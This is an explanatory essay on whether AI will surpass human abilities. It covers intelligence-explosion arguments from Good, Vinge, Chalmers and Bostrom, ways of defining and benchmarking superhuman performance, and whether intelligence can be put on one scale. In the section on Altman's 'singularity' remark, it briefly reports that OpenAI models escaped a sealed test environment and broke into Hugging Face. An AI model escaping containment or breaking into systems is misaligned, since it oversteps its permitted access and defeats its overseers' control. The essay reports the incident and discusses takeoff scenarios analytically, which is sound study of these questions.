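# Will artificial intelligence outpace human abilities? The arguments for and against

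## The claim and its history

Whether artificial intelligence will outpace human abilities depends on how both change. Those who think it will hold that machine abilities are growing faster and will overtake human ones in every field of intellectual work. Many add that machines will speed up their own improvement once they can do AI research. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, but for decades people discussed it mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. In the mid-2020s the heads of some technology companies began to say it was already happening.

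In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as any computational system that shows complex behaviour conducive to reaching goals. This definition covers both a program that only plays chess and the long-standing project of building a generally intelligent agent. Today's best-known systems are built on a *model*, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During *training*, software runs the model on huge quantities of data and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other or with people. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. A *superintelligence*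 is far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest, though authors differ on which humans to compare it with.

### Five claims in one

People who disagree about whether machines will overtake us are often disagreeing about different things. At least five claims travel together:

- Machines can match human ability (parity).
- They can exceed it (superiority).
- They will do so across all domains, not only in some (breadth).
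- They are improving faster than humans are (outpacing).
- Their improvement will speed itself up, because better machines will be better at building machines (self-acceleration).

A machine that surpasses humans at a task has also matched them at it. Otherwise, serious people accept some of the claims and reject others. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, expects machines to outperform us increasingly at tasks that people have long treated as measures of intelligence. He also thinks that nothing built so far comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, and that major improvements to AI will continue to come from humans for the foreseeable future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may come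 close to human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow far beyond ours.

Self-acceleration could also begin before AI reaches parity with people. A machine that is worse than people at most things might still program well enough to shorten the research that produces its successor.

### Rate and level

A machine *surpasses* people if it performs better than a stated group of them on stated tasks under stated conditions. It *outpaces* them if it improves faster than they do. Neither implies the other. For example, a pocket calculator from 1980 surpasses nearly everyone at long division but has not improved since.

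Two made-up cases show how much a machine's rate of improvement and its level of ability can differ. Both put ability on a single scale, which is a large assumption, with humans starting at 1 and improving by 1% a year. One machine starts at 0.1 and doubles every year. It matches humans when 0.1 × 2^t = 1.01^t, so t = ln 10 / ln(2/1.01), or about 3.4 years. The other machine also starts at 0.1, but each year it closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 0.8. Its level after t years is 0.8 − 0.7 × 2^(−t).

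| Year | Humans | Machine that doubles | Machine with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 12.80 | 0.79 |

The machine with the ceiling improves faster than humans for six years but never passes them. For the first two years it is even ahead of the machine that doubles, so anyone judging by early progress would have picked the wrong one. You can predict future levels from a measured rate only if you also have some reason to think the rate will last.

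Thorstad points out another ambiguity in self-acceleration. The doubling machine adds more each year in absolute terms (0.1, then 0.2, then 0.4), but its percentage growth stays the same, so whether it is "accelerating" depends on which of the two is measured. The growth rate also affects the timescale. At a steady 2% a year, a thousandfold gain in intelligence would take almost 350 years, while with a doubling every two years it would take twenty. Thorstad notes that most authors who predict an explosion have something faster than either in mind.

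### From Turing to Kurzweil

The British mathematician Alan Turing found the question "Can machines think?" too ambiguous to answer, because people disagree about what "machine" and "think" mean. Swarthmore College's *Alan Turing's Idea* recounts that in 1950 he proposed replacing it with what is now called the Turing test. A year later, he warned that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, Turing thought that we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

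In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I.J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism that Turing's warning lacked. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make.

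Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as superior to every human at every intellectual activity, so he assumes parity, superiority and breadth from the start. In his famous passage, he argues only for self-acceleration.

Later writers often leave out the end of the passage. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes it in full, including the condition that the machine is the last invention we need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Good was not a pessimist, though. His article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks more accurate, since today's leading systems are neural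 networks.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first attempt at the idea in print. The version that spread was his paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how the prediction could fail. Hardware progress would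 level off because nobody could automate the design work behind it, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never "wake up".

Between Vinge's two pieces, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) put the feedback into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In his model, c is the size of the computer science community, including artificial members, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at rate R enlarges the community, so dc/dt = Rx. A larger community makes computing cheaper faster, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A is set so that the original community doubles x every four years. Together, these equations imply that c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. With the figures Solomonoff thought realistic, this happens about eleven years after the artificial community equals the human one.

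Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would be reached. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. He made the milder forecast of at least hundredfold growth over those eleven years. This depended on computing costs continuing to fall, and he admitted that expecting them to do so was partly a matter of faith in technologies nobody had yet discovered.

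The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with a 2005 book. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 there will be a singularity in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Neither date has come yet, nor has the end of Vinge's window. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an estimate of 2021 in a 1996 essay but later disowned it.

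### Chalmers's three steps

Academic philosophers mostly ignored all this until David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, with the proviso "absent defeaters" attached to every line:

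1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. Amplification relies on Good's reasoning and needs a further assumption about how gains in intelligence lead to gains in design ability. All three premises require a single measure of intelligence for people and machines, which Chalmers adopts as a simplification.

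The timing is looser than the word "explosion" suggests. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war would count, and so would a collective decision to halt the research. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers admits that the distinction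 is sometimes unclear. A shortage of resources, for example, might stop researchers from using a capacity, or it might mean that they never had it. Because the conclusion is conditional, someone who expects a defeater can accept the whole argument and still expect no superintelligence.

The argument was useful mainly because people who disagreed with it had to say which step they rejected. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, summarises the journal symposium that followed. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield attacked the emulation argument for equivalence, denying that the brain is computational. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, doubted that the methods that produce AI would extend to AI+. Igor Aleksander objected to amplification, arguing that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. The economist Robin Hanson accepted every premise but thought long-run economic trends gave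 a better reason than Good's recursion to expect human-level AI soon.

### Bostrom and the recent exchange

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made speed the central issue. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical review, lists the routes to superintelligence he considered: recursive self-improvement, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. According to Thorstad, Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and thought it highly likely that a takeoff would be one or the other. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Chalmers's claim of "within decades" is far weaker.

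Thorstad's article replies to both of them. He takes the singularity hypothesis to be that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he argues that neither author gives enough reason to expect such fast and prolonged growth. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author answered recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*, using both philosophical arguments and evidence about progress in machine learning. They conclude that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention in both a weak and a strong form.

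However, the two sides are arguing about slightly different claims. The abstract of Davidson's paper describes the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. That could happen without any machine becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. The question is also unsettled outside philosophy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

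### A loose word

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, his company had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Klainerman quotes a similar remark by Altman from June 2025, that "we are past the event horizon", and one by Elon Musk from a few months before that, that we were on the event horizon.

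Two academics, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, replied within a week in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They wrote that the term has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself too fast for humans to predict or control. They argue that current systems do neither. A model's parameters do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. AI systems help generate training data and write code, but humans start the process. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale.

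The term "singularity" has more than one meaning. Vinge's 1993 paper allows for a singularity through brain-computer interfaces or improved human biology, with no self-improving machine involved. Chalmers found three senses in use. In the loose sense, ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and Altman could defend his remark fairly easily on that reading. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, which nobody thinks has happened.

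Riemer and Peter's point about fixed parameters is weaker than it looks as an objection to the core sense, because Good imagined one machine designing the next, and a model can do that without altering itself. Their stronger objection is that people still start each round of training, so the process stops when they do and is not yet the one Good described.

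## What it would mean to surpass human ability

Ayers and colleagues took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) calls this an easy win for the AI and says that in such comparisons, the people's mediocrity is often more striking than the machine's competence. Physicians replying to strangers on a forum may write much less carefully than they would for their own patients.

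A claim that a machine is "better than humans" is incomplete without details of which humans, using which tools, with how much time and money, and on which tasks. People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether machines have overtaken us, because they fill in these details differently.

### People, tools, costs and tasks

AI could be compared with typical adults, typical experts, the best individual alive or a large organisation. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses only adults who already have the skill in question, so a machine's English writing would be compared with that of people fluent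 in English. For some tasks, the choice of group makes a huge difference. Most adults with a secondary education could only guess at what a chest X-ray shows, while the adults who can read one are mostly radiologists.

Tools matter to the comparison because people rarely work without them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and machines the same instructions, response format and external tools. This gets awkward when the tool is an AI, because a person who can consult the machine being tested should rarely do worse than it does.

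Benchmark scores usually leave out cost. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, compares machines with teams of experts under identical constraints and price caps. He sets rules for counting software fees, processor time and human supervision, so that nobody can present a bigger budget as greater ability. A machine can also become cheaper than experts without becoming more capable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that if current trends in hardware and algorithms continue, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would take just under $1,000 in ten years.

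The choice of tasks is at least as contentious. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as a natural reference point for AI progress, arguing that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities shaped by selective pressures. It proposes instead to measure how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that humans cannot do. That may well be a better goal for engineers. However, anyone who wants to know whether machines will overtake people still has to choose some tasks that people do and compare the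 two.

### The main definitions

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition mostly settles how broad the system's abilities must be, but it doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, and people can disagree about which domains are "of interest".

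Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These forms surpass us in different senses. A speed superintelligence might produce nothing that a person could not produce with enough time, in which case it would surpass people only when time is limited.

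*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* mainly objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three ways: for the whole range of human cognitive abilities, for a single measurable quantity, and for skill at prediction and planning. His definition of superintelligence relies on the whole range of abilities, but his argument for explosive growth needs a single quantity. The objection is strong unless those abilities can be combined into one number.

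Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale and rate narrow systems separately from general ones. Their examples date from 2023. The top two rows follow the version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through an online marketplace |
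| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

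A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, even if it does worse on some and much better on others. Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on this scale. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI were describing level 1. Most other definitions correspond roughly to level 2, and OpenAI's charter is closest to level 4, so two people who both say "AGI" can mean systems three levels apart.

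Level 2 is also harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests. Different people translate Finnish and practise tax law, and nobody alive matches the median skilled adult in most fields of mental work. Genewein and colleagues equate level 2 with a system "roughly as intelligent as a single human". That comparison fits if nearly everyone can do the tasks, but not if they include the work of specialised professions.

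Genewein and colleagues use a much larger comparison group for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. One AI system may run as millions of copies at once, so it is unclear whether to count it as an individual or a group, and this definition avoids having to decide. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise defines superintelligence as outperforming "collective human expertise".

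Comparing an AI with humanity's best collective effort is difficult, though, because people become more capable as their technology improves. In principle, they could always match a superintelligence by building one of their own and having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the humans' technology. At a minimum, their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

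Nobody could run this contest, so applying the definition requires judgement rather than measurement. The definition also limits only the humans to 2010, so a machine trained on later research would beat the human team at some problems because other people had solved them since then. It still gives a sense of scale, since the human team is about the size of a research field or a large corporation.

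Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative test, "human obsolescence", which counts a system as superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They reject it partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, since people using AI might keep adding something long after the AI had outperformed any unaided group. They also think it encourages the common mistake of assuming that people would be obsolete. They argue that even if people could add no more thinking to the system's work, it would still take people to get it to produce things that people find useful. This second objection seems to apply more to the name than to the test, which measures only whether humans improve the results.

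*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines "supercompetent" and "supercooperative" AI for an economic model of firms. The model gives each person and each machine a score for each productive skill and one for coordination, the ability to work well with others. An AI is supercompetent if it beats every human at every productive skill. It is supercooperative if output per copy rises without limit as more copies work together, whatever its other skills.

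In one model, an AI is superintelligent if it "dominates the convex hull of human capabilities". The convex hull is the set of average scores that human teams could have. To dominate it, the AI must score at least as high as every point in the set on every skill, including coordination. A team's average on a skill can never exceed its best member's score, and a person working alone counts as a team, so the AI only has to match the best individual at each skill. That is still very demanding, because the best programmer and the best negotiator are different people, but it is much less demanding than outperforming an entire research field.

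Elsewhere in the paper, Imas and colleagues use a stricter definition of superintelligence, which also requires the AI to be supercooperative. An AI that beat every human at everything would meet the looser definition, but it would fail the stricter one if its copies got in each other's way. This could matter in practice. They cite benchmark results in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks.

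Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who helped popularise the term AGI, co-wrote the levels scale, *From AGI to ASI* and *Organizing Intelligence*, so the differences between these definitions do not come from rival schools of thought.

### Two people and a machine

Suppose the world contains two people and two skills, coding and writing. One person scores 10 at coding and 2 at writing, and the other scores the reverse. A machine scores 7 at both. Assume it coordinates exactly as well as they do, and that large teams of any kind eventually become inefficient. Has the machine surpassed human ability?

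| Test | Score needed at each skill | Does the machine pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | above 6 | yes |
| Competent on the levels scale, if both people count as skilled | at least 6 | yes |
| Competent on the levels scale, if only the specialist counts as skilled | at least 10 | no |
| Better than every individual | above 10 | no |
| Better than the pair, averaging their scores | above 6 | yes |
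| Better than the pair, each doing what they are good at | above 10 | no |
| Human obsolescence | high enough that the people add nothing | no |

The two rows about competence use the same definition and scores, and differ only in whether someone who scores 2 at writing counts as a skilled writer. The two rows about the pair differ in how the people work together. The machine wins if every job needs both skills at once and the pair's abilities average out, but it loses at both coding and writing if the coder and the writer can split the work.

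The machine also fits only one of the two descriptions of "minimal AGI" in *Organizing Intelligence*. The general definition is an AI that lies inside the convex hull. Here the hull is the straight line from (10, 2) to (2, 10), where the two scores always add up to 12. The machine's scores add up to 14, so it lies beyond the line. It is too good to be minimal AGI under this definition, but it is not superintelligent, because a specialist beats it at each skill. In the paper's worked example, however, minimal AGI only has to match or exceed the average person working alone without beating the best human at every task, so the machine qualifies.

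In an example close to one from Imas and colleagues, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Overall competence is measured by the harmonic mean, which is 2/(1/a + 1/b) for scores a and b and penalises weaknesses heavily. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. A machine with a competence of 3 would therefore be well above the typical individual but still much less productive than a mixed team.

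The model also has coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing, so any test of individual skill would rank them last. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70 in the model's units, but in a team she earns 2.41 because she makes everyone else more productive. A benchmark that tests people one at a time would miss most of her value, and could make a machine look able to replace her when it isn't.

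Some definitions require very little superiority. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls a general AI superhuman if it beats a human player in at least one game and never does worse than that player in any. Human experts must also not rate its strategy below average. If each skill is a game, the machine at (7, 7) can qualify against the average person but not against either specialist.

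### Performance and competence

All of these tests compare scores, but a score can be a poor guide to ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

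Developmental psychologists have learned that a subject can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Babies who drop their favourite toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the original difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, named Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

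Firestone argues that researchers should compare people and machines just as carefully. He recommends giving machines human-like limitations, giving humans machine-like ones, and adapting the task to each. Human vision, for example, is sharp only in the centre, whereas an image classifier may receive every part of a picture at the same resolution. The classifier may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually say anything. If their answers differ, the cause may be the test rather than a deep difference in how they process images.

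A machine may have an ability despite making bizarre errors, and it may score highly without the ability a person would use to get the same score, for example by memorising the answers. Memorisation can be enough to surpass people on a particular test, but competence matters for predicting how the machine will do on tasks that nobody has tested yet. Claims about surpassing humans in virtually all domains depend heavily on such predictions, because nobody can test every domain.

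### What makes a baseline fair

A human baseline can be set too low or too high. Collins's physicians may have been too weak a baseline. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite error, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. It argues that critics examine the machine's performance very sceptically but pay little attention to how they chose and scored the human equivalent. Someone who dismisses a language model for making things up, for instance, should check how often people do the same under similar questioning.

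Even with a good sample of people, testing humans and machines under identical conditions may not be fair. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a long series of trials favours the machine, because people get tired and algorithms do not. People also bring knowledge they cannot switch off. A driver watching for pedestrians also understands street signs, while an algorithm trained only to spot pedestrians does not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* advises holding conditions constant, which is in some tension with these points. The best response is probably to decide what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to give a job to a machine should include human fatigue in the test, since it is part of the job, but a scientist studying whether the machine has a particular ability should try to remove the effect of fatigue.

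A claim that an AI model "beats experts" could mean that it outscored five graduate students who had no internet access, so readers need to know how the researchers made the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities in AI models, requires developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there was no human baseline, they must explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible.

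### Does a machine have to understand?

Some people would say that a machine has not really surpassed us unless it understands what it is doing or is conscious. Morris and colleagues, however, define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, so a system does not need to think like a human or have any experiences to qualify. Their reason is largely practical, since scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and so nobody could apply a definition that required it. They allow that research into the inner workings of models may eventually make it possible to measure processes too.

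If surpassing human ability means only getting better results, then Stockfish surpasses every human at chess, whether or not it understands the game. Under this definition, we can't infer from a machine's surpassing humans whether it has a mind or whether we owe it anything. And because memorisation can produce good results, we can conclude little from a high score unless the test is broad and new.

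Requiring understanding also has drawbacks. If a machine made better discoveries than every human scientist, more cheaply and in every field, someone who requires understanding might still have to say that it had not surpassed scientists at science. They would also need some way to detect understanding other than by looking at results, because John Searle's argument is that a program could behave exactly as if it understood without understanding anything. The machine's lack of understanding would also do little to protect the scientists' jobs.

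When "understanding" just means what Firestone calls competence, the two sides are closer than they seem, because both can look at how a system copes when the task changes in unfamiliar ways. Consciousness is harder to assess this way. Firestone separates the question of whether machines process information as people do from whether they are "minded" in some deeper sense.

The choice of tasks can also make consciousness relevant again. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* notes that a full list of human cognitive abilities would include forming social connections, reflecting on the meaning of life and examining one's own desires. A results-only test can compare a machine's poems or advice with a person's, but if friendship requires feeling something, the test cannot establish whether the machine is anyone's friend. People who use such a test therefore have to leave some human activities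 out of "virtually all domains", or count only their observable parts.

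## Whether abilities can be put on one scale

Someone who has chosen which people and tasks to compare still needs a single ordering, from less to more intelligent, to say whether the machine is more intelligent than the people. Claims that AI is "twice as intelligent as last year" or "improving faster and faster" also require the gaps between positions in that ordering to have sizes. In the same way, someone who knows only the order in which runners finished a race can't tell which of them were speeding up.

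### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a way to rank every possible agent. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and expressed it mathematically.

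An agent here is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because not every agent understands instructions. A dog learns a trick from treats without anyone explaining the goal. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

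Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a perfect score of 1 in a 20-bit environment adds as much as a score of about 0.001 in a 10-bit one.

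Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that usually chooses the simpler pattern will score well on this measure.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible score.

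No program can compute this measure exactly, because none can find the shortest description of every environment. Nobody can therefore look up where people or language models rank on it, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls it unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

K also depends on the choice of reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, and that this number is small for any reasonable machine. That limits the effect on complexity, but the weights depend on complexity exponentially, so even a 20-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that even AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if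 it uses the same reference machine as the measure. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes favouring environments that a computer can run quickly over those with short descriptions. Both weightings are reasonable, but they may rank agents differently.

### One capacity or many

Legg and Hutter assume that scores from very different environments can be added together. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) treats this assumption as a sign of *intelligence realism*. Realists hold that intelligence is the same single process in all systems, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. *Intelligence pluralists* hold that intelligence consists of many different processes, that each makes sense only in its own context, and that no universal standard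 exists for comparing them. Many researchers fall in between, and few state their position.

When larger models do better on many kinds of task, realists can interpret this as progress towards one general capacity, while pluralists can interpret it as separate improvements on separate benchmarks.

Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. This method would work very badly in a forest, which has obstacles and plenty of landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best overall, and that each suits particular animals in particular places. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that this abstract problem exists only in the mind of the scientist describing the ant.

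That answer is more persuasive about ants than about AI. If a translation agency gives a person and a language model the same contract, both have the same task because the agency set it, however each works internally. It is hard to argue that comparing them on that task is meaningless. A milder pluralism, which accepts comparisons on each task but denies that there is a correct way to combine them, is much harder to answer.

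Pluralism has its own problem. If any mental strategy that works in its context counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists ask instead about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is.

The best evidence for realism is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*, but others regard *g* as a statistical artefact. As Chalmers notes, even if *g* is real, correlations between abilities in humans may not hold in machines.

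### Why the weights matter

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the "linear model", in which AI progresses from narrow systems through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They define intelligence almost exactly as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments, but conclude that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices.

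Abilities are hard to put on one scale when, for example, a person scores 0.6 on each of three tasks while a machine does very well on two and very badly on the third.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average, equal weights | Average, Task C counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Machine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The machine is ahead as long as Task C counts for less than 1.3 times as much as each of the others. The scores don't determine whether it should. The weights can also change unintentionally. If a researcher splits Task C into two similar tasks and gives all four equal weight, the machine falls to 0.51 again. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root, which penalizes a very low score more than averaging does, gives the machine only 0.44 even with equal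 weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that whatever score a system gets on one model of general intelligence, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result. They also think that using humans as the standard is hard to justify. People learn languages easily but have poor working memories and do arithmetic slowly. It would be just as fair to use dolphins as the standard, and people would then score very low on echolocation.

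IQ tests don't put human and machine abilities on one scale. In people, a high score is informative because it tends to go with other abilities. Language models can already score above the human average, but someone would have to show that a high score goes with the same abilities in machines before interpreting it the same way.

However, arbitrary weights do not make every ranking arbitrary. A law firm could weight tasks by the hours its staff spend on them and get a useful answer about that firm. Some comparisons also give the same result under any sensible weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. Their argument rules out a complete ranking of all systems, but many pairs can still be ranked. A pair is hard to rank when each system is much better than the other at something important, as is probably true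 of a person and a current language model.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls machines like the one in the table *savant systems*, meaning that they exceed normal human ability in at least one respect and fall below it in others. She puts chatbots in this category. They are too broad to count as narrow AI, but they have weaknesses that most adults do not.

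Schneider contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", which would behave just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things to qualify. She warns that anyone waiting for a human-like machine as a sign that superintelligence is coming may never see one. The machine in the table could improve at Task C until it beat the person at everything, without ever having a human-like set of abilities.

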